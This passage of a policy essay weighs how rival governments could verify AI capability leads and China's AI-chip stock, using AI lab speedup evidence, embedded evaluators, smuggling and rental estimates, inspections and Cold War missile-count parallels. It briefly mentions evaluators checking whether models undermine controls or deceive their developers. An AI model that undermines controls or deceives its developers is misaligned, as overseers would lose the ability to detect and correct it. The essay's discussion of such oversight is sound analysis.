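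METR's estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's data, and the evidence from Anthropic's staff is weaker still. Users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A twelvefold gain in productivity is compatible with only a doubling of the overall pace if AI speeds up some of the work and leaves the rest unchanged. When AI makes a fraction $f$ of the work 12 times as fast, the total time falls to

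$$1 - f + \frac{f}{12},$$

which is one half when $f$ is about 55%. The remaining 45% might consist of waiting for experiments to finish, for example.

The staff may also be wrong about their own productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes even a fourfold increase in working speed as very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that the results provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

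In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) observed that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition and graded the result. But in November the company attributed its faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A rival therefore can't safely assume that AI has doubled the pace at every American company.

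### Reasons to hide strength, exaggerate it or look weak

Companies admit to hiding some of what they know. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

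There is also some evidence that Anthropic understated its progress. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement was defensible, since Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it gave readers the impression of a smaller speedup than the private version would have.

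Anthropic also had reasons to exaggerate. It was preparing to go public, and investors like to hear that a company's product is improving faster. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slowdown, and rapid progress made his case seem more urgent. The optimistic productivity surveys fit these motives, but they could just as easily reflect employees' enthusiasm. METR's main finding is harder to dismiss as promotion, because METR reached its own conclusions and its researchers had not expected much acceleration. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

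Exaggerating to deter a rival would require Anthropic to draw attention to its strength, and the redactions do the opposite.

A company might instead want to look weak, to win government support or looser rules. DeepSeek's admission that V4 Pro was behind may be an example, or it may be honest. To look weak for long, a company would have to keep its best model private, and outsiders might suspect this only when a later release improved by much more than they expected. K3.1 Pro's large improvement at hacking could raise that suspicion, but Moonshot says it trained the model on security tasks, which is a simpler explanation.

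### Tests before release

Government institutes can test some models before their public release, as Britain's institute did with Mythos Preview. Such testing gives a government a better estimate of its own country's position, as long as companies submit their strongest models promptly.

Outside testers have usually received models late. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, published a primer on the internal use of AI, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, in 2025. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testers who receive a nearly finished model shortly before release will miss dangers that arise earlier, while the developer is already using the model. Apollo was writing about safety, but its argument also applies to estimates of the lead, because a test just before release reveals little about how long the developer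 has had the model, and a company may never submit a model that it doesn't plan to sell.

Companies can also restrict what testers publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it access to a version without the usual safeguards and to the model's unedited reasoning, neither of which was available to customers. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

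### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise for his company. Such evaluators can examine models during training and talk to the people who build them.

Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture, which it would pay directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal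 tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

These terms are stronger than those for METR's separate study of acceleration, which began earlier. For that study, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. Under the new terms, it can't block publication, and it can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

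OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine the controls on them. They have access to some unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Goodfire will analyse models' inner workings during training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

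Several researchers complained that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but agreed that the terms fell short of the pledge.

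Apollo's terms let OpenAI limit the evidence. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

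Employees may also be cautious. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

None of the four OpenAI assessments was designed to measure how capable the company's models are compared with anyone else's. METR's study of Anthropic comes closer, but it mainly compares Anthropic with its own past. It also relies on benchmark scores that Anthropic supplied, since METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. Embedded evaluators could probably help estimate the lead, but they would need to test the strongest internal models themselves and record when each was ready.

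### OpenAI's published prediction scores

A company can also publish a measurement of its internal models without releasing them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did this on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more important.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

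$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i.$$

A lower score is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce important new results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects models that score between 0.70 and 0.68 to show further abilities.

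Perplexity scores are a poor guide to the lead because they cover only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the improvement between them came from later stages, including training to reason before answering. Two countries' models could therefore have the same perplexity and very different abilities.

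Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens and has an average loss of 0.8 per token, while another splits it into 200 and averages 1.0. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second looks 25% worse per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this.

Comparing companies would also require testing their models on the same text. OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, which found no comparable figures from other developers. A Chinese company couldn't run the test without that code, and if OpenAI shared it, the company could train on it.

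### What would convince a rival

A government that tests its own country's models may learn that its companies are further ahead than it thought. That is useful before a negotiation, because the government can't honestly declare models it doesn't know about, but its rival sees only the declaration and not the test results.

Beijing would have reason to doubt an American evaluator's report on unreleased models if the findings suited American negotiators. Washington might want Beijing to believe, true or not, that no American company has a model much better than those on sale, because this would calm Chinese fears of a hidden lead. Washington could also use a finding that American companies are far ahead to support a demand for a larger share of the permitted computing power.

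A private evaluator such as METR is more independent of the government than CAISI, which had to stop publishing its assessments on officials' orders. METR also published a finding that was awkward for Anthropic, because critics accused the company of speeding up AI while warning about its dangers. This suggests METR wasn't writing to please Anthropic. The finding would do less to reassure Beijing, since evidence of rapid American progress strengthens Washington's position even when it embarrasses an American company.

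The redactions add to the problem. METR could tell the public that its conclusions depended on evidence it had seen and could not share, and many American readers were willing to trust its judgment. A Chinese negotiator would have to trust both METR's judgment and Anthropic's choice of what to remove. Testing by another country helps only if the rival trusts that country, and Britain, whose institute tested Mythos Preview, is an American ally.

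Governments could take a more limited step to establish holding times by arranging for each company to publish a hash of a model's weights when it finished training. This is the same kind of code that would show whether either side had altered its half of a joint test. If the company later released the weights, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had the model by the date the hash was published. DeepSeek and Moonshot could do this with their open-weight models. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models secret, so they would have to let an inspector compare the files. Each company would also need to preserve the original file, since any further training would change the hash. Even then, the hash would not show whether the company had a better model that it had never declared.

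## Estimates of China's stock of AI chips

Counts of China's AI chips are still very imprecise, even though chips are harder to hide than models. A developer can keep an unreleased model on a few servers, but the chips that train and run AI for a whole country fill large buildings and use a great deal of electricity. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated that Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

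### How analysts add up a stock

A country's compute stock $C$ has four sources and one loss:

$$C = L + S + D + R - W.$$

$L$ stands for licensed imports, $S$ for smuggled chips, $D$ for domestic production, $R$ for capacity Chinese companies rent abroad, and $W$ for chips that have worn out or gone out of service. Analysts usually convert chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers.

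Licensed imports are the easiest part of the stock to count, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. ChinaTalk puts them at about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. Nearly half of that comes from 1.5 million H20s, each counted as 0.15 of an H100. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to satisfy American limits on arithmetic speed.

That conversion is open to dispute. A chip training a model spends most of its time on arithmetic, but a chip running a finished model (inference) is often limited by how fast it can get data from memory. The H20 has unusually fast memory and, according to ChinaTalk, is arguably better than an H100 at inference. If each H20 counted as one H100, the same licensed imports to China would equal about 1.7 million H100s instead of 460,000.

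The choice of measure also changes the comparison between Huawei and Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, the peak speed of Nvidia's B300 on 4-bit numbers is 6.75 times that of Huawei's Ascend 950DT, but the B300's memory is only twice as fast. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index for inference that accounts for memory and chip-to-chip communication. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

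Comparing chips by peak speed also assumes that they are always busy. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips exchange data, and many sit idle while they wait for it. How much time this wastes depends on software, and Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. Researchers at DeepSeek found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. ChinaTalk's conversion rates the same chip at 77%. Across the 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count, the difference is about 109,000 H100-equivalents. However, Huawei connects 384 chips in a single fast system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's, and a rating of individual chips does not capture that advantage.

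Negotiators could choose a unit for measuring chip stocks once they had decided what to limit. Arithmetic speed suits a limit on training, while a measure that includes memory suits a limit on how many copies of a model a country can run. Including memory makes China's stock look larger, which would benefit China if an agreement froze each country's present share, but not if it set the same ceiling for every country.

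### Huawei's output

Estimates of domestic production depend mostly on Huawei. In 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that China could make at most 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips that year, as Zafar reported in *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000. A Bloomberg report, relayed in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure, which implies about 300,000 for 2025.

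These figures may not all cover the same chips. Bloomberg's covers only the 910C, while Epoch AI's covers every Ascend chip. Kessler was describing what China could make, and much of Huawei's output in 2025 used foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled. If Kessler meant chips with Chinese-made dies, his figure and Epoch AI's could both be roughly right. His estimate may instead have been too low, and as an official who runs export controls, he had an interest in a figure that showed them working.

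Counting dies as chips can double an estimate. Bloomberg reported that Huawei might make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. Each 910C chip contains two dies, so this could mean as few as 800,000 chips.

A ceiling that was correct for 2025 could also become outdated quickly. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that China's main chipmaker, SMIC, would soon be able to make enough dies that their supply would no longer limit Huawei's chip production. It estimated that making millions of Ascend dies would take at most 20,000 wafers a month, out of SMIC's total advanced capacity of at least 45,000. Epoch AI now considers memory the main constraint.

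The estimates for 2026 are no closer together. Epoch AI's figure is 880,000 H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, expects between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents, according to the Hudson Institute. ChinaTalk rates the B200, a slightly older Nvidia chip, at about 2.5 H100s. If the B300 is rated the same, the Institute for Progress's range is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, and even the top of that range is less than half of Epoch AI's figure. National loyalty can't explain the difference, because both organisations are American and both conclude that Huawei is far behind Nvidia.

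ChinaTalk counts several smaller Chinese chipmakers as well as Huawei, and estimates domestic production through the end of 2025 at 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Replacing Epoch AI's 2025 figure with Kessler's ceiling would remove 600,000 Huawei chips, or about 336,000 H100-equivalents at ChinaTalk's average rating. The total would fall to about 568,000, just above the bottom of ChinaTalk's range.

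### Smuggled chips

Companies don't report smuggled chips, so analysts start from the known cases and estimate how many others there were. In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. ChinaTalk treated the median as 140,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates 103,000 H100-equivalents from the same model, because about a third of the chips in it are older and slower.

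ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 comes from a simulation run 200,000 times, each time drawing every unknown quantity at random from a plausible range. The median was 240,000 H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk raised to 312,000 after news of one large criminal case. Adding 2024 gives a total of 452,000, with a range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the same quantity in two ways. Estimating how many chips left legitimate supply chains gives a median of 530,000, while estimating sales inside China gives 700,000. Combining the two gives a median of 660,000, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

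The combined range is narrower than either original range because Epoch AI averages the two simulations, so high draws in one can offset low draws in the other. Averaging is reasonable if the two methods make unrelated errors. But some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence, and if journalists have missed most of the trade, both estimates could be too low. The true uncertainty may therefore be wider than Epoch AI's range.

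The largest unknown is the share of chip smuggling that has been discovered. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If the share is 10%, the known cases imply eight times as much smuggling in total as they would if it were 80%.

Customs records provide some separate evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the cases Epoch AI lists, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 140,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents. This supports the view that smuggling was substantial, but doesn't establish whether the total was 300,000 or 1.6 million.

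### Capacity rented abroad

Before November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent most of the chips they were not allowed to buy. In December 2025, for example, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, those chips are equivalent to about 37,500 H100s.

Nobody has published a total of the chips China rents that is based on cloud providers' own records. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts the number between about 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. For the upper limit, King started with the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025, then subtracted the chips that belonged to Chinese customers or to firms without a cloud business and those that American AI developers were using. This left the chips available to rent. The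 lower limit is the sum of the rentals that journalists and companies had disclosed, and King thought it was probably closer to the truth. ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of about 1 million and a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

The Institute for Progress expects rentals to make up a quarter of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026, as Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. ChinaTalk estimates that they already made up 36% a year earlier.

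Observers also disagree about what rented chips can be used for. ChinaTalk suggested that delays in sending data between China and foreign data centres would probably prevent large training runs. A reader replied that distance was no real obstacle to training, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad mattered more. The reader seems to be right about distance, since the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models.

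Chinese companies can use chips they rent abroad, but the US government can cut off their access, whereas chips in China would remain there if relations broke down. An agreement that limited current AI training would need to count rented chips, but a government worried that a rival might abandon the agreement would give those chips less weight.

### A range for the end of 2025

The table combines the published estimates for 31 December 2025. The middle column gives ChinaTalk's medians. The low and high columns use the ends of the published ranges, with Epoch AI's upper limit for smuggling. No source estimates how many Chinese chips had gone out of service, so the low column assumes that 10% of the chips inside China had, and the other columns assume that none had.

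| Part of China's stock | Low | Middle | High | US-to-China ratio if only this part varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed imports | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 | 5.1 to 4.8 |
| Smuggled chips | 194,000 | 452,000 | 1,600,000 | 5.4 to 3.5 |
| Domestic production | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 | 5.6 to 4.6 |
| Rented abroad | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 | 6.0 to 3.7 |
| Out of service (assumed) | −115,000 | 0 | 0 | 5.2 to 5.0 |
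| **Total** | **1,634,000** | **2,842,000** | **5,070,000** | |

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at that date, or about 14.2 million H100-equivalents. King attributes about 16 million to American cloud providers. The ratios in the table use the midpoint, 15.1 million, minus the chips China rents, to avoid counting those chips twice. This assumes that American companies own all the rented chips, which slightly understates the American stock because some of the providers are Japanese or Southeast Asian.

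The middle estimate is then

$$\frac{15.1 - 1.03}{2.84} \approx 5.0.$$

If every uncertain figure favours the United States, the ratio of US to Chinese compute is $(16 - 0.6)/1.63$, or about 9.4 to one. If every figure favours China, it is $(14.2 - 1.8)/5.07$, or about 2.4 to one. An agreement that froze the current ratio would give China about 10% of the two countries' combined compute in the first case and 29% in the second.

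Smuggling adds the most uncertainty to China's total, with a gap of 1.4 million H100-equivalents between its low and high values. But rentals affect the ratio most, because each rented chip adds to China's compute and subtracts from America's. If the high column used King's limit of 9 million, rentals would have a far greater effect, and China would have more than twice as much usable compute as the United States. King considers 9 million much too high, but the public evidence on rentals does not rule it out as firmly as one would expect for so large a number.

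The range of 2.4 to 9.4 for the ratio is deliberately wide, because its ends assume that every estimate errs in the same direction, which is unlikely. ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million appears to make the same assumption. ChinaTalk describes it as a 90% range, but its limits are almost exactly the sums of the lows and highs of the four parts. If the errors in the four parts are unrelated, a rough calculation gives about 2.2 million to 4 million, and a ratio between 3.5 and 6.3. However, the errors may well be related. Strong Chinese demand would increase both smuggling and rentals, while easy rentals would make smuggling less attractive.

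Counting only the chips in operation could reduce the estimated American lead. The world total of 20 million counts chips sold, and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* assumes that only about 16 million of them were operating by the end of 2025. If a fifth of the American chips were not yet installed and all the Chinese ones were running, the middle ratio would fall from 5.0 to 3.9.

### Estimates from demand and from Beijing

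A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute China would need for the models it was training and running, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The two authors compared results only after they finished. The agreement is encouraging, but the second author called the method less precise than counting chips and said both estimates might be wrong by similar amounts.

Chinese official figures fit these estimates only loosely. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports data from a Chinese industry conference showing that the country had 788 exaflops of AI computing capacity in June 2025, measured in 16-bit arithmetic. A thousand H100s provide about one exaflop at that precision, so this is roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents. A reader of ChinaTalk's first article pointed to a government speech that gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025. If that figure is also for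 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, fairly close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China. It equals only about 800,000 if it is for 8-bit arithmetic.

The official total doubled in six months, but the market research firm IDC had projected growth of about a third. China may have installed chips very quickly, or the two figures may use different definitions. A Chinese declaration in a negotiation would need to specify which hardware it covered and the precision of the arithmetic.

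### The chip rules of 2026

In 2026 the American government allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, under licences that reportedly covered up to 75,000 chips per customer. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so seven customers buying the maximum could have added more H100-equivalents than all the licensed chips in ChinaTalk's total. But few deliveries seem to have followed, so an estimate that counted every chip the licences allowed would have badly overstated China's stock. In August TrendForce (2026), a Taiwanese research firm, still described shipments to China as highly uncertain and expected domestic suppliers to take nearly 90% of the Chinese market for high-end AI chips.

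On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on rented computing power that requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will provide more than a set amount of it to companies from China and certain other countries, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators that already served such customers had 90 days to obtain a licence. Most chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also began to require a licence.

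If the rule ended all Chinese rentals, the middle ratio at the end of 2025 would rise from 5.0 to 8.3. A single American regulation could therefore change the ratio by more than all the uncertainty about smuggling. The timing was also politically awkward. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the department published the rule on the day President Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping in China. A baseline dated October would include the rentals, but one dated the following March might not, so each government would have a reason to argue about the date.

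Early reports suggest that the rule had some effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* summarises a Reuters report that Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Bloomberg reported that data centres in the region had spare capacity. Both would be surprising if Chinese companies had been renting very little. Neither shows how much they had rented, but data centre operators could provide a fairly direct measure by disclosing how much capacity became empty. Tom's Hardware also suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, but a delayed release is weak evidence for that, since developers postpone models for many reasons.

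### Satellites and electricity

Satellites can help most with estimating the number of chips inside China. Satellite images can't distinguish licensed chips from smuggled ones, but that distinction may not be necessary for a baseline. If analysts could find every large data centre in China and estimate its capacity, they could estimate $L + S + D - W$ as a single figure, without guessing how many chips were smuggled.

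Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of one site in Inner Mongolia. From satellite images, Epoch AI judges when each building is complete, looks for moving fans and water vapour on the cooling towers, and estimates the power supply from the cooling equipment. It put the site's capacity at 19,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, 41,000 in May and 81,000 in August, with 170 megawatts of power for the computers. A baseline set in March would have missed about three quarters of the August capacity.

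The images do not show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI infers them from company statements and which chips were available at the time. For a building due in 2028, it starts with a reported capacity of 100,000 chips and assumes the building will be 76% full, the reported average for the area. Each chip is equivalent to roughly half an H100, so the estimate is about 38,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 50,000 if the building were full.

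Electricity is a rough guide to computing power for the same reason. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. An analyst who knew a data centre's exact power use but not the age of its chips could therefore be wrong about its computing power by a factor of five. Satellites could count missile silos during the Cold War, but they cannot see the chips inside a building.

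Smaller sites are easy to miss. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated Epoch AI's figures on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because coverage was limited and Chinese sources were opaque. Smuggled chips may be especially hard to find if their owners spread them over many ordinary data centres. Satellites also can't show who is using a computer, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, so they don't reduce the uncertainty about rentals.

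### Declarations, inspections and chip tracking

An inspector inside a data centre can see what a satellite cannot. Suppose a country declares its racks of chips and inspectors open $n$ of them at random. If a fraction $f$ of the declared racks are empty or contain weaker chips, the inspectors will find at least one with probability

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

If 5% of the racks are false, inspectors who check 60 have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are false, they need to check about 300 for the same chance. They would also have to test the chips briefly, since a broken chip looks the same as a working one.

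These inspections are much better at detecting exaggeration than concealment. A country that declares too many chips has to show inspectors chips it doesn't have, whereas one that declares too few can leave a whole building off the list, and random checks of the listed buildings will never find it. Inspections would therefore work well for an agreement to cut from current levels, which tempts each side to inflate its starting figure. Under an equal ceiling, countries would be tempted to hide chips, and inspectors would need satellite images, electricity records or informants to direct them to undeclared sites.

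Chinese companies might also be reluctant to declare smuggled chips, because doing so could expose their suppliers to prosecution and cut off further supply. The parties could ask only for the number and type of chips, not their origin, but the United States would then have to accept a baseline that credited China with chips obtained in breach of American law.

Tracking would follow chips from the time they leave the factory. A bill before Congress in November 2026 would ask the Commerce Department to track AI chips to keep them from reaching unauthorised places, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). A system that began now would miss the chips already in use, but this matters less as the stock grows. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling, today's untracked chips would make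 up a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two.

In China the untracked share would shrink more slowly. If Huawei's expected output for 2026 were the only addition to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates are in the country, the older chips would still make up about two thirds of the stock at the end of the year. An American tracking system would also leave out Huawei's chips. To include them, Beijing would have to set up its own tracking and let the United States check it, and it would probably object to American tracking devices in Chinese data centres.

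Rented capacity should be the easiest part to verify, even though it now has the largest effect on the ratio. The provider and the customer both have contracts and bills, so each government could get the figure from companies under its own influence and compare it with the other's declaration. The November rule gives the US government part of this information by requiring overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their users. Malaysia's trade minister has also said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Rentals below the licensing threshold might not appear in American records but would still appear in the Chinese customers' accounts.

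## Soviet missiles and Warsaw Pact troops: one count settled, one never

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed for years about how many long-range missiles the Soviets had and how many soldiers the Soviets and their allies kept in Central Europe. By 1972 both governments trusted the missile count enough to sign limits that depended on it. They were still disputing the number of soldiers in 1989, when the troop talks ended without a treaty. The rivals were the same in both cases, so the comparison helps show what makes a count hard to settle and whether an unsettled count is enough to prevent an agreement.

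### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could reach American cities from Soviet territory. The first two Sputnik satellites soon followed. An internal CIA history (1975) traces the controversy over the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in these weapons, to an American intelligence estimate from the same year. The estimate's drafters thought the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might even be a crash effort.

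The Americans knew that the missile worked but had very little evidence of how many the Soviets had put into service. Each agency therefore estimated the programme's probable pace and projected it forward. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), which a CIA official received that May, lists the 1960 estimates shown in the first three rows of the table.

| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs ready to fire | For mid-1961 | For mid-1963 |
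|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50 to 100 | |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 | 75 to 125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960. By September 1961 the CIA was warning that the joint figure of 50 to 100 was probably too high, according to a memorandum published by the State Department. That month, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) lowered the estimate to 10 to 25 launchers. Censors have removed most of its information about sources, but the CIA's history credits intercepted communications and secret agents as well as photographs.

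Analysts could recognise a missile site because the launch areas at Soviet test ranges closely resembled those in the field. They thought they had good coverage of more than half the territory where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. They had found five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, two of them in places nobody had suspected. Many of the places they had suspected turned out to be empty. The upper figure of 25 allowed for a few complexes they might have missed.

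The forecast for 1963 also changed: it now depended on construction that satellites could watch for, and an error would become visible within months. For the low figure, the analysts assumed that the Soviets would finish eight complexes of eight launchers each, which with the 10 existing launchers makes 74. For the high figure, they assumed 12 such complexes and 25 existing launchers, which makes 121.

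The Air Force still put the present force at about 50. It argued that the first Soviet ICBM had been available early and had performed well, so the Soviets must have deployed it in substantial numbers. The other agencies thought the missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely and that Moscow was waiting for a better one. The new evidence reduced the largest difference between the agencies from 150 missiles to about 40, but it didn't produce complete agreement even within one government.

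After seeing the same evidence, the agencies kept their estimate of 250 to 300 medium-range missile launchers, most of them within range of NATO countries in Europe, and became more confident of it. This makes it less likely that the analysts had simply become more optimistic about Soviet forces in general.

Soviet propaganda had encouraged the belief in a large ICBM force, as bargaining theory predicts for a side that gains by looking strong. The two governments were nowhere near agreeing on missile limits in 1961, so the missile gap didn't block a treaty. But Washington could now check a Soviet claim without Soviet help, which mattered for later talks.

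### A freeze at unequal numbers

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an interim agreement on offensive missiles in May 1972. It held the United States to its existing 1,054 ICBM silos and the Soviet Union to 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The Americans could increase their submarine launchers from 656 to 710, and the Soviets theirs from 740 to 950, if they dismantled one older launcher for each new one. The United States therefore had 1,710 launchers in total, and the Soviet Union had 2,358, or 38% more.

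*Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) prepared American officials for domestic criticism that the agreement "ratifies not parity but Soviet superiority." Critics would add that the Soviets could catch up in MIRVs, missiles carrying several warheads that are each aimed at a different target, while the United States had to accept having fewer launchers.

Washington could accept the interim agreement partly because it did not limit MIRVs or heavy bombers, where the United States was ahead. According to the SALT II figures, even in November 1978 the United States had 1,046 MIRV launchers to the Soviet Union's 704, and 574 heavy bombers to 156. In 1972 the Soviets led in launchers, while the Americans led in warheads and bombers. The two governments could sign without deciding which measure of strength was right, because they only had to agree about silos and submarine tubes.

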